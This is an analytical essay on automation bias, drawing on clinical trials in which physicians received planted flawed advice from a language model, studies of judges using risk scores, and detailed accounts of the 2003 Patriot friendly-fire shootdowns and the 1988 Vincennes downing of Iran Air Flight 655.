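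The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for those with error-free advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 20. The score gave credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). On the leading diagnosis alone, the groups scored 76.1 and 90.5 per cent respectively, and the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

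These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed group came with sound advice. If physicians in that group matched the control group on the sound cases, they scored only 54 to 62 per cent for their leading diagnosis on the flawed ones, depending on whether the gap is adjusted. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted the model. Some physicians assigned to flawed advice therefore never read it, and the effect on those who did was probably larger.

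Most of these physicians may still have reached the right diagnosis despite the errors, whereas the radiologists usually did not. The physicians had trained for the task, could consult other sources and could ignore the model altogether, and any of these might explain the difference. As in the mammogram study, nobody worked without AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. GPT-4o is well behind current models, but this matters less here than in a test of the model's accuracy, because the researchers planted the errors.

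People do not always become better at spotting errors when they have the chance to investigate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people to judge answers from a version of GPT-4 after telling them that it was usually but not always right. In one study, 192 participants assessed answers to hard questions on which the model scored 75 per cent. If accepting a wrong answer was as bad as rejecting a right one, the rule for justified reliance implies that a participant who knew nothing about a subject should have accepted every answer, and would have been right three times in four. Accepting a wrong answer was therefore not in itself a sign of bias, and checking was worth the effort only if it led to more correct judgements than accepting everything.

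In a second study, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching the answers online, including the wrong ones. An effective search would, on average, have made them less confident in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues discuss confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who starts with the model's answer may look for reasons it is right.

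Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outscored both the model alone and people alone. They probably did so largely because they answered the questions they knew and left the rest to the model. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### Objections to planted errors

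The most serious objection to these experiments is that their aids fail far more often than many machines in service. Skitka's aid failed on 12 per cent of events, the suggestions to radiologists were wrong in 30 per cent of the last 40 images, and the advice in the Pakistani trial was flawed in half the cases. Researchers can hardly reproduce much lower error rates, because 40 people who each made 100 decisions with an aid that failed once in a thousand would encounter only four errors between them.

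Nobody can say in general which way this distorts the results. People who see frequent errors have reason to grow suspicious, so they may be more vigilant in a laboratory than they would be after years with a dependable machine. But people also have good reason to trust a dependable machine more, and following it into a rare error may be an unlucky result of a sound policy. Experiments with these mostly accurate aids also provide little evidence about how people treat systems that are wrong or irrelevant much more often, including many that warn doctors about prescriptions.

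The researchers also decide how convincing the planted errors are. A planted error may be easier or harder to spot than a real one, and this affects the catch rate as much as the person's vigilance does.

Participants also have little to lose. Skitka's students were earning course credit, and the patients in the Pakistani trial were fictitious. Real danger might make people check more carefully, but it might also make them more likely to follow the automation if they expect more blame for ignoring a true warning than for obeying a false one. Mosier and colleagues tried to vary how accountable their pilots were, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, though, and it may mean that careful pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments.

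Professional training does not remove automation bias either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from a case study that interface design contributes to the bias even among highly trained pilots.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which an experiment that tests only wrong advice will miss. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a trial much like the Pakistani one but without planted errors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises the results. Fifty physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, and those with only conventional resources scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model on its own scored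 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians who had the model therefore missed most of its potential benefit, either because they rejected good advice or because they did not ask it the right questions.

Medical Economics reports a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. It also reports that about three-quarters of studies on algorithm aversion find it, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

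The two medical trials are compatible, because doctors who can't easily distinguish a model's good advice from its bad advice will follow some of the bad and ignore some of the good. Their main problem would then be low sensitivity, in the sense of signal detection theory, rather than too much trust or too much scepticism.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a national-security task, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the experiment cannot show how trained officers would behave, but it suggests that a little knowledge of AI may make over-reliance more likely.

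### Why judges seem different

Evidence from the courts suggests that judges do not over-rely on risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is no sign in the research that judges treat the scores as a substitute for thinking. Judges often override the scores, which have changed their decisions only modestly. In Virginia, where courts use a risk tool in sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the tool's influence on judges declined over time, whereas growing complacency would have increased it.

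One explanation is that judges have more time than pilots or air-defence crews. This is plausible because people with more time can consult other evidence, and Skitka's results suggest that failing to do so causes many commission errors. However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give no figures for how long judges spend on a decision, and I know of no study that has given judges the same risk scores under different time limits.

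Time pressure probably does not fully explain how often people follow automated advice. The Pakistani physicians had about twelve minutes a case and still followed flawed advice. In a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, volunteers who made bail predictions changed them in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, although they lacked a judge's experience.

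Extra time is most useful when people can use it to check whether a recommendation is correct. The students in Skitka's experiment could have caught a wrong directive by reading a gauge, but a judge has no instrument that shows whether a defendant will offend. With another ten minutes, a judge can read more of the file, and may find either useful information the algorithm lacks or a vivid detail that doesn't help predict whether the defendant will offend.

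The tools may matter more. Their predictions are only moderately accurate, so judges often have fair reason to doubt a score. Strict and lenient judges also weigh the two kinds of mistake differently. Under the rule for justified reliance, judges should override such a tool far more often than pilots override a dependable instrument.

The judicial studies also measure something different from the laboratory experiments, because nobody plants false scores in real bail hearings. A small overall effect may therefore hide judges who follow some bad scores and reject some good ones. Judges in Virginia did not appear to be carefully looking for the tool's errors when they departed from its advice. Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures, and that Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice implied.

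Judges may also have less need for a machine's shortcut because they already use others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), a rule with two factors best described the bail decisions of three-quarters of the participants. A judge who ignores the risk score and adopts the prosecutor's figure shows no automation bias but has not examined the case independently.

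## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An air-defence crew soon learns that it has hit a friendly aircraft, whereas judges seldom learn whether a risk score was wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries twice fired after their computers reported enemy missiles that did not exist. They destroyed a British Tornado early on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen.

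In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, Hawley (2007) concluded that the operators had shown automation bias. But investigators also found faulty equipment, missing communications and permissive rules, which could have led even a careful crew to fire.

### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station on a truck, where two soldiers sit at screens. The computer tracks objects in the air, classifies them and displays each one as a symbol. A battalion command post directs several batteries and combines their reports.

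Patriot needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley calls the automatic mode mostly all-or-none because it gives operators few chances to influence an engagement without stopping it.

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among ordinary air traffic, where there are far more chances to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to engage ballistic missiles too quickly for operators to manage each step.

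Hawley believes that Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War made the Army complacent. In CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*, Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation of the system, estimated that it made two to four successful intercepts out of 44 in that war.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reported that the procedures for operating Patriot were largely automatic by 2003. The board thought this suited a heavy missile attack but not a war with few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights. Patriot batteries in Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not to shoot down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

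### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. Its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the screen showed one heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an IFF interrogation, received no reply and launched a missile. It hit the aircraft at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men instantly.

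The RAF board of inquiry found that much had gone wrong before the crew had to decide. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit display did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The board thought a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

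The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the board. Hawley's 2007 review gives less than ten seconds, and Cummings and colleagues' review of drone supervision gives about fifteen seconds for Patriot crews. The board's figure deserves the most weight because the board had witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder. The shorter figures may refer only to the last stage of an engagement.

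The board also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting could therefore have prevented the accident even if the crew had not recognised the error. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the missile had been real, because it would have been heading for their own radar.

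It is unclear whether this was a failure to veto or a mistaken approval. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile, which sounds like approval by consent, whereas Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The crew acted within the rules of engagement. US Central Command, which directed the war, found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

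### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired again. Hawley explains that they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to ready. The order required human consent in a system that otherwise fired unless an operator stopped it.

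On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk with another F/A-18 when a Patriot battery near Karbala reported an incoming Iraqi missile. According to Central Command's account in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the battery alerted the battalion command post, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, detected what seemed to be the same missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it.

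At the command post, the tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once the launchers were ready, nothing else prevented the system from firing, and the first available launcher fired.

The Washington Post reported that the command post had ordered the launch. But the passage from Central Command's summary in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* is closer to Hawley's account. It says that two missiles were launched after an order to bring the battery "to launch status", and that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire, and the standby arrangement failed because the same order both prepared the launchers and released the missiles.

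Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, adds details about Echo Battery, which fired the missiles. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had been embedded with the battery but left before the launch, and relied on unnamed sources. They said the symbol looked highly credible and the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery's own position. The crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone could check.

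### A misread aircraft or a false track

According to Central Command, operators at two batteries and the command post mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley, however, wrote in 2017 that electromagnetic interference had produced a false ballistic missile track, with no real object behind it. As the Patriot missile neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been, it switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

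The evidence does not clearly favour either account. Central Command did not explain in its summary how the operators could have confused a plane with a much faster missile. In 2007 Hawley himself had described the aircraft as misclassified, though he may have learned more by 2017. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the Army command responsible for Patriot also wrote in its history of the war that electronic signals had interfered with one another and that this could have contributed to the shootdown.

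The speed reading might have exposed the mistake if the computer had misclassified a real aircraft, but a false track might have shown a misleading speed as well as a misleading symbol. An IFF interrogation would not have distinguished a false track from a missile, because neither can reply.

The operators should have trusted the reports from the two batteries less if the batteries' errors could have the same cause. Central Command found that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Suppose each radar shows a false missile on one night in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both will do so on the same night once in 10,000 nights. If the same interference always affects both, it will happen once in a hundred nights, and the second report adds no evidence. Batteries with the same equipment, working close together,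 could easily share a cause of error.

### How much automation bias explains

The best evidence for automation bias comes from how the Army trained its crews. Hawley's 2007 review describes an organisation that encouraged operators to trust the system without question and drilled them in routines more than in judgement. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's investigation, complained of the operators' "absolute trust in automation". Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but crews did not learn about this in training, and their procedures did not allow for it. CBS News reports that the military confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one, a Patriot unit using simulated missiles would have shot down four F-16s.

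Riggs cites an Army report that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but that units in Kuwait never heard about them. In the Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, Douglas (2003) also lists the failure to share such anomalies between locations. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

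All this makes it likely that the crews trusted the computer too much, but it doesn't prove that they fired for that reason. Skitka's students followed wrong directives even though accurate gauges were in front of them, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado looked for other evidence. They sent an IFF interrogation, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm what the computer had reported.

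The strength of that silence as evidence depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. A missile never replies, so if one friendly aircraft in a hundred fails to reply, silence multiplies the odds that an object is a missile by a hundred, but if one in four fails, it multiplies them by only four. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, so silence was weaker evidence than the crew probably supposed. The computer had also used the lack of a reply to classify the Tornado, so anyone who then took the silence as independent confirmation was counting the same evidence twice.

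The crew had one general reason for doubt. Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, and no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. But on the war's third or fourth night, the crew could not yet be sure that none would. The RAF board found that the crew's training had covered generic threats instead of those specific to Iraq, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

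McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), explains the Tornado's loss more broadly by asking which controls should have kept a friendly aircraft safe and why each one failed. Without a data link or the second set of IFF codes, the battery depended on one means of identification, and the Tornado's equipment for it was broken. On this view, telling crews to be more sceptical would not give them a better way to identify the next aircraft.

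Hawley largely agrees. He warned against blaming the operators too much and traced their mistakes to earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. Many of those people knew, or could have known, how often the system erred, so excessive trust in the computer describes the Army's conduct better than that of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Still, a more sceptical crew might have waited, and the RAF board thought that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft.

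Automation bias explains less of the F/A-18's loss. The operators accepted the missile track too readily. But if Hawley is right about the order, the tactical director was trying to keep the option to fire open, not accepting a recommendation to fire, and misunderstood what the system would do next. A clear display of the firing mode, or a separate order to engage, might have prevented the shootdown even if everyone had trusted the computer just as much.

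The Army's board of inquiry nevertheless recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch, because it thought there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias.

The timing supports Hawley's objection. White's father told reporters that the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. In that time, the tactical director would have had to realise that the order had caused a launch, conclude that the track was wrong and get the missiles aborted. Riggs also reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, which would have made it very hard for the board to work out what the operators had seen. Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

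### Two in eleven, or two in 41,000

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were mistakes. This figure is very uncertain because there were so few engagements. If we treat them as independent samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent.

The average also combines two kinds of target with different results. One of the ten engagements against supposed ballistic missiles was a mistake. The only engagement against a supposed anti-radiation missile destroyed the Tornado.

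Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights, with a 95 per cent interval from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. Patriot looks much safer by this measure, but many of those flights may never have come near a battery. However, several batteries could each observe the same aircraft many times. The Defense Science Board estimated that 60 batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, enough for even a very rare error to cause an accident.

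Both rates are correct. The 18 per cent is the share of Patriot engagements that were aimed at friendly aircraft, and the one in 20,000 is the share of sorties that ended in a shootdown. Neither rate measures how often crews overrode the computer, because neither includes the occasions when it reported a missile and the crew did not fire.

Even a very low error rate can produce a high proportion of false tracks. If, hypothetically, the system misread one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false tracks over 41,000 sorties, alongside nine real missiles. Almost a third of its missile reports would then be wrong, even though it had classified 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly.

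Even so, a crew with no other evidence might be right to fire. Under the rule for justified reliance, with four false tracks for every nine real ones, a crew should hold fire only if letting a real missile through would do less than about 44 per cent of the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. Soldiers who expected chemical warheads are unlikely to have thought the harm from a missile would be that small. If there was time, it would be better to check the track or wait.

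The example also shows why nobody can tell from the shootdowns how well crews caught errors. In every row below, crews engage all nine real missiles and shoot down two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of engagements are mistakes.

| Sorties misread as missiles (hypothetical) | False tracks | False tracks that crews reject | Catch rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
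| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 2 | 50% | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 39 | 95% | 78% |

From top to bottom, the rows range from crews that never question the computer to crews that reject nearly every false track. We can't tell which row is closest to what happened in Iraq without a record of the false tracks that crews declined to engage.

### False tracks that crews did not engage

No official count of these decisions is public, but Riggs describes several. On the night White died, his wingman's aircraft also appeared as a ballistic missile on the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they examined the flight data first and did not fire. The next day, Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but its commanders did not trust the system and held fire.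 Riggs's sources believed the 15 tracks were friendly aircraft.

According to these reports, crews rejected 16 false missile tracks and fired on two, but the resulting catch rate of 89 per cent is not a sound estimate. Echo's crew probably made one decision about the whole screen, not 15 separate ones, and it had just taken part in a fatal mistake. A sudden salvo of 15 missiles was also easier to doubt than a single missile. Riggs's sources are also not always reliable on details. The article says in one place that the Tornado appeared on the radar as a ballistic missile and in another that it appeared as a cruise missile, but the RAF inquiry found that it had appeared as an anti-radiation missile.

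The reports still show that Patriot crews sometimes overrode the computer. Alpha's case is especially useful because Echo, a battery with the same equipment, faced similar errors on the same night. Alpha had more time because it was further to the rear. It may also have been under less pressure, whereas Echo's crew believed a missile was about to hit them. With only these two cases, we can't separate the effect of time from the effect of fear.

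There were many more false tracks than these. Riggs reports hundreds, and CBS News cites an Army report of them at various Patriot sites across the region. CBS News also says the computers usually corrected such mistakes themselves. When a false track vanished before anyone had to act, the crew had not overridden it. So if there were 200 false tracks and crews fired on only two, we could not conclude that the crews caught the other 99 per cent.

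Someone outside the crew also prevented at least one mistake. Before the invasion, Riggs watched soldiers in a command post concentrate on an apparent ballistic missile. Then an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

Government Executive reports that in another incident, a crew had left its battery in automatic mode to take cover when the radar mistook an American F-16 for an enemy. Nobody was in a position to reject the computer's classification. The F-16's pilot fired at the battery and damaged its radar. The battery launched no missiles, so this misidentification is not among the 11 engagements.

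A false override rate, the share of real missiles that crews wrongly declined to engage, is just as hard to calculate. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, according to an Army history described by the Arms Control Association, and Patriot engaged nine. Of the other 14, four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. The Army gave no official explanation for the remaining nine, although it implied that at least three were not heading for anything that needed protection. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot had engaged every ballistic missile that threatened an area it was defending, which suggests that crews rarely, if ever, rejected a valid warning of such a missile.

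### Who could authorise a launch afterwards

After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley explains that a battery could then engage only with specific approval from the Air Force controlling authority. This made an unintended launch much less likely, because a battery could no longer fire on its own crew's judgement or through a misunderstanding within its battalion.

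The restriction also made Patriot much less useful against ballistic missiles. The Arms Control Association notes that crews had to detect and engage the short-range FROG-7 within roughly 90 seconds. Hawley considered outside approval impractical in the time such engagements often allow, and wrote that the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat.

Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, and no more ballistic missiles arrived, so the new arrangement went untested there. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios for battalion command posts and better identification software among the later improvements. The Army also revised its training, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes continued in operational tests, particularly when operators met situations they had not practised. In 2017 Patriot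 units still needed the Air Force's permission to fire.

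## The Vincennes and Gettysburg shootdowns: when people misidentify the target

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with about 290 people on board. The ship's computer was tracking the airliner correctly, whereas in both Patriot shootdowns of 2003 the computer reported a missile that did not exist.

The *Vincennes*, a highly automated warship, fired on the wrong target, and its captain could have held fire. Whether this was another failure to override a machine depends on what the machine had recommended. The fullest evidence is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It contains an inquiry by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and comments by two of his superiors, General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, and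 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The two superiors disagreed about how much the crew's mistakes had mattered.

### The seven minutes of the flight

The Vincennes was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with Iran's air force. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter there on 25 June and had flown a patrol every day since. Intelligence reports had warned of an unusual attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

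Flight 655 also left late, at 06:47 UTC instead of the scheduled 06:20. The F-14 patrol had begun at 07:00 on each of the two previous days, so the delay made the flight look less like the scheduled airliner and more like an F-14.

A standing order required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The Airbus so had that label before anyone had examined it, although ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day. Crist later had the order corrected.

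About three minutes into the flight, an operator sending IFF interrogations received a Mode II reply, which suggests a military aircraft. The reply carried a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator announced an F-14, and the crew entered that identification into the ship's system. Several people had also heard a report of F-14 activity that they believed came from the ship's intelligence room, but the staff there denied making it. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

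The ship's tapes and the crew's testimony give this sequence, with distances in nautical miles:

| Time (UTC) | Distance | Aircraft's altitude | What happened on the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 feet | The radar detected the aircraft |
| about 06:50 | 40 | climbing | The crew identified it as an F-14 |
| about 06:51 | 28 | climbing | The ship told its superiors that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
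| about 06:52 | 20 | passing 10,000 feet | Captain Rogers held fire |
| after 06:53:45 | 15 to 12 | climbing | An operator reported that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 | about 13,000 feet | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

The distance at 06:54:05 is an estimate from the aircraft's speed of 383 knots. Crist put the aircraft nine miles away when Rogers decided to fire, which is hard to reconcile with the time and place of impact.

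The ship's crew warned the aircraft repeatedly by radio and got no reply, but the silence was weaker evidence of hostile intent than it seemed. Some warnings went out on a military frequency, and the Navy had told arriving ships in a briefing that commercial aircraft would not answer on it. Others went out on the international distress frequency, but Fogarty found that the standard wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. An airliner's crew might have heard a warning without knowing it was for them.

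Experience also made it easy for a crew to mistake a civilian aircraft for a military one. Of the 150 aircraft that US ships in the Gulf had challenged in the previous month, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. A count of departures from Bandar Abbas would have suggested a civilian aircraft, since ten civilian flights were scheduled that day, compared with roughly one F-14 patrol.

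### What Aegis contributed

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missile control. Aegis tracks many objects at once, but the chairman wrote that it was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", a judgement the designers had left to people.

Navy analysts who examined the ship's tapes found that the data were accurate. Both the altitude measured by radar and the altitude transmitted by the aircraft rose steadily until the missiles hit. Aegis sent its own IFF interrogations every minute. The only reply it recorded from Flight 655 was in Mode III, which both airliners and military aircraft use, with the code air traffic control had assigned to the flight. No target set off the ship's automatic alerts during the engagement.

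The crew therefore had no automated recommendation to override. They misread correct data, so a log of overrides from that morning would have had no entry for Flight 655. The only recommendation that Rogers rejected came from a person, who asked to fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles. He waited because the ship had not detected the radar emissions that a fighter might give off.

The false reports of a descent came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped monitor aircraft. He announced over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending and speeding up as it headed for the ship, and by the end he was shouting. His own display would have shown it climbing. Three other people on watch supported him, though it isn't clear that they reached that view independently.

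The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed the reports on as fact without looking at the console in front of him, which displayed the correct data. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He trusted colleagues he knew to be reliable, whereas automation bias would have led him to believe the screen.

Normally another officer might have caught the mistake. But Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer into the advisory post, leaving a less experienced one to coordinate the team that tracked aircraft. Crist thought the change had been sensible at the time but had removed a second check on the team's reports.

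### Scenario fulfilment

Fogarty could not explain why the coordinator's reports contradicted the tapes, so he asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested scenario fulfilment, in which people read new data as confirming the situation they already expect. The coordinator had no doubt that an F-14 was attacking. An attacking fighter might well dive and accelerate, so under stress and fatigue he may have perceived what he expected.

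Part of his report was true. The aircraft was gaining speed, which is normal for an airliner after take-off, but to someone who expected an attack it looked like the start of one.

Scenario fulfilment is plausible here but hard to prove. The medical team arrived after the hearings had closed and had to reconstruct events from the testimony and tapes. A simpler mistake might explain the first report that the aircraft was descending. Its distance was falling while its altitude rose, and a hurried operator could have confused the two numbers. That would not explain why he kept repeating the report, or why nobody corrected him.

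Automation bias means giving too much weight to a machine's output, while scenario fulfilment means giving too much weight to an expectation, which may come from an intelligence briefing, a colleague or a computer. The two can therefore occur together, as they may have when a false symbol led a Patriot crew to expect a missile and shoot down the Tornado.

The two explanations predict opposite beliefs about the aircraft's altitude on the Vincennes. A crew that trusted its computer too much would have accepted the displayed climb, but this crew believed the aircraft was descending, which no instrument had recorded. The remedies differ too. Training people to be more sceptical of computers might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would have given the Vincennes's officers even less reason to check the readout.

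The IFF reply fits automation bias better. The operator relied too heavily on one instrument, treating one or possibly two readings as enough to identify the aircraft, even though the reading never reappeared and Aegis kept receiving only Mode III. However, the instrument had not recommended any action, and the reply was probably a real signal from a different aircraft.

### How the displays contributed

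The operator's mistake about the IFF reply was partly due to the design of his equipment, which accepted replies only from within a chosen band of distance, called a range gate. He had set the gate over Bandar Abbas when he first interrogated the Airbus. The gate did not follow the selected aircraft, so he had to move it by hand as the Airbus flew towards the ship. Otherwise, he could receive a reply from another aircraft at the airport. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, and Crist considered a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas a plausible source. A gate that moved with the selected aircraft would probably have prevented the confusion.

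The altitude was also harder to follow than it should have been. Rogers and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens that showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude in real time. They had to check a small console readout for that. Rogers did not usually read his own because he thought his operators were better trained to do it.

Crist wrote that a quick look at the readout would have shown his adviser that the aircraft was climbing. If the readout gave only the current altitude, such as "12,000 feet," the adviser would have had to remember or look up an earlier figure to know whether the aircraft was going up or down. The chairman recommended that the Navy look into displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. After visiting a mock-up of the system, he also suggested that captains needed some way to separate crucial information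 from the rest.

The screens could also make a person's guess look like a computer's finding, because they displayed each aircraft's classification alongside radar measurements. Crist thought that once the crew had entered "F-14" into the system, the label became a "positive, authoritative identification". An officer who saw it later might not have known that it rested on one operator's reading. If anyone accepted the label because it was on the screen, that was close to automation bias, although a person had made the original error.

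Nobody can check whether this happened, because the system kept no usable record of what the captain and his two principal officers did at their consoles. Investigators could not tell what they had called up or looked at.

These faults help explain the crew's mistakes, but the case is still not a failure to override. A clearer display would have helped the crew identify the aircraft, while a better way to reject the computer's advice would have made no difference.

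### Whether the altitude error mattered

Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The chairman thought it unlikely that this report alone would have been decisive. He pointed out that only 20 to 30 seconds had passed between the first such report and the decision to fire, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. He did not think the F-14 label had been critical either, because without it the aircraft would have kept its original hostile label and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

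Crist and the chairman also seem to have disagreed about the timing. Crist said the adviser gave Rogers false reports during the final minute and forty seconds. The chairman's shorter interval fits the evidence better, because Fogarty established that Rogers received correct altitudes until about 06:53:45, 20 seconds before he turned the key.

Twenty seconds was still long enough for Rogers to change his mind. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, he had permission to fire, it was labelled an F-14, and it had not answered his warnings, but he held fire. By the time he turned the key, the aircraft was closer and he had heard that it was diving towards him. He testified that the descent was one piece of information among many, and its effect can't be separated from that of the shrinking distance.

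A hypothetical calculation suggests that each view has some merit. Suppose that half of all attacking aircraft would be descending at that distance, but only 2 per cent of airliners that had just left Bandar Abbas. A captain who initially thought an attack as likely as not would put the chance at 96 per cent after hearing that the aircraft was descending, and at 34 per cent after hearing that it was not. A report that it was climbing would have been reassuring but would not have ruled out an attack, which is the chairman's point. The false report of a descent, however, would have made the captain nearly certain that the aircraft was attacking.

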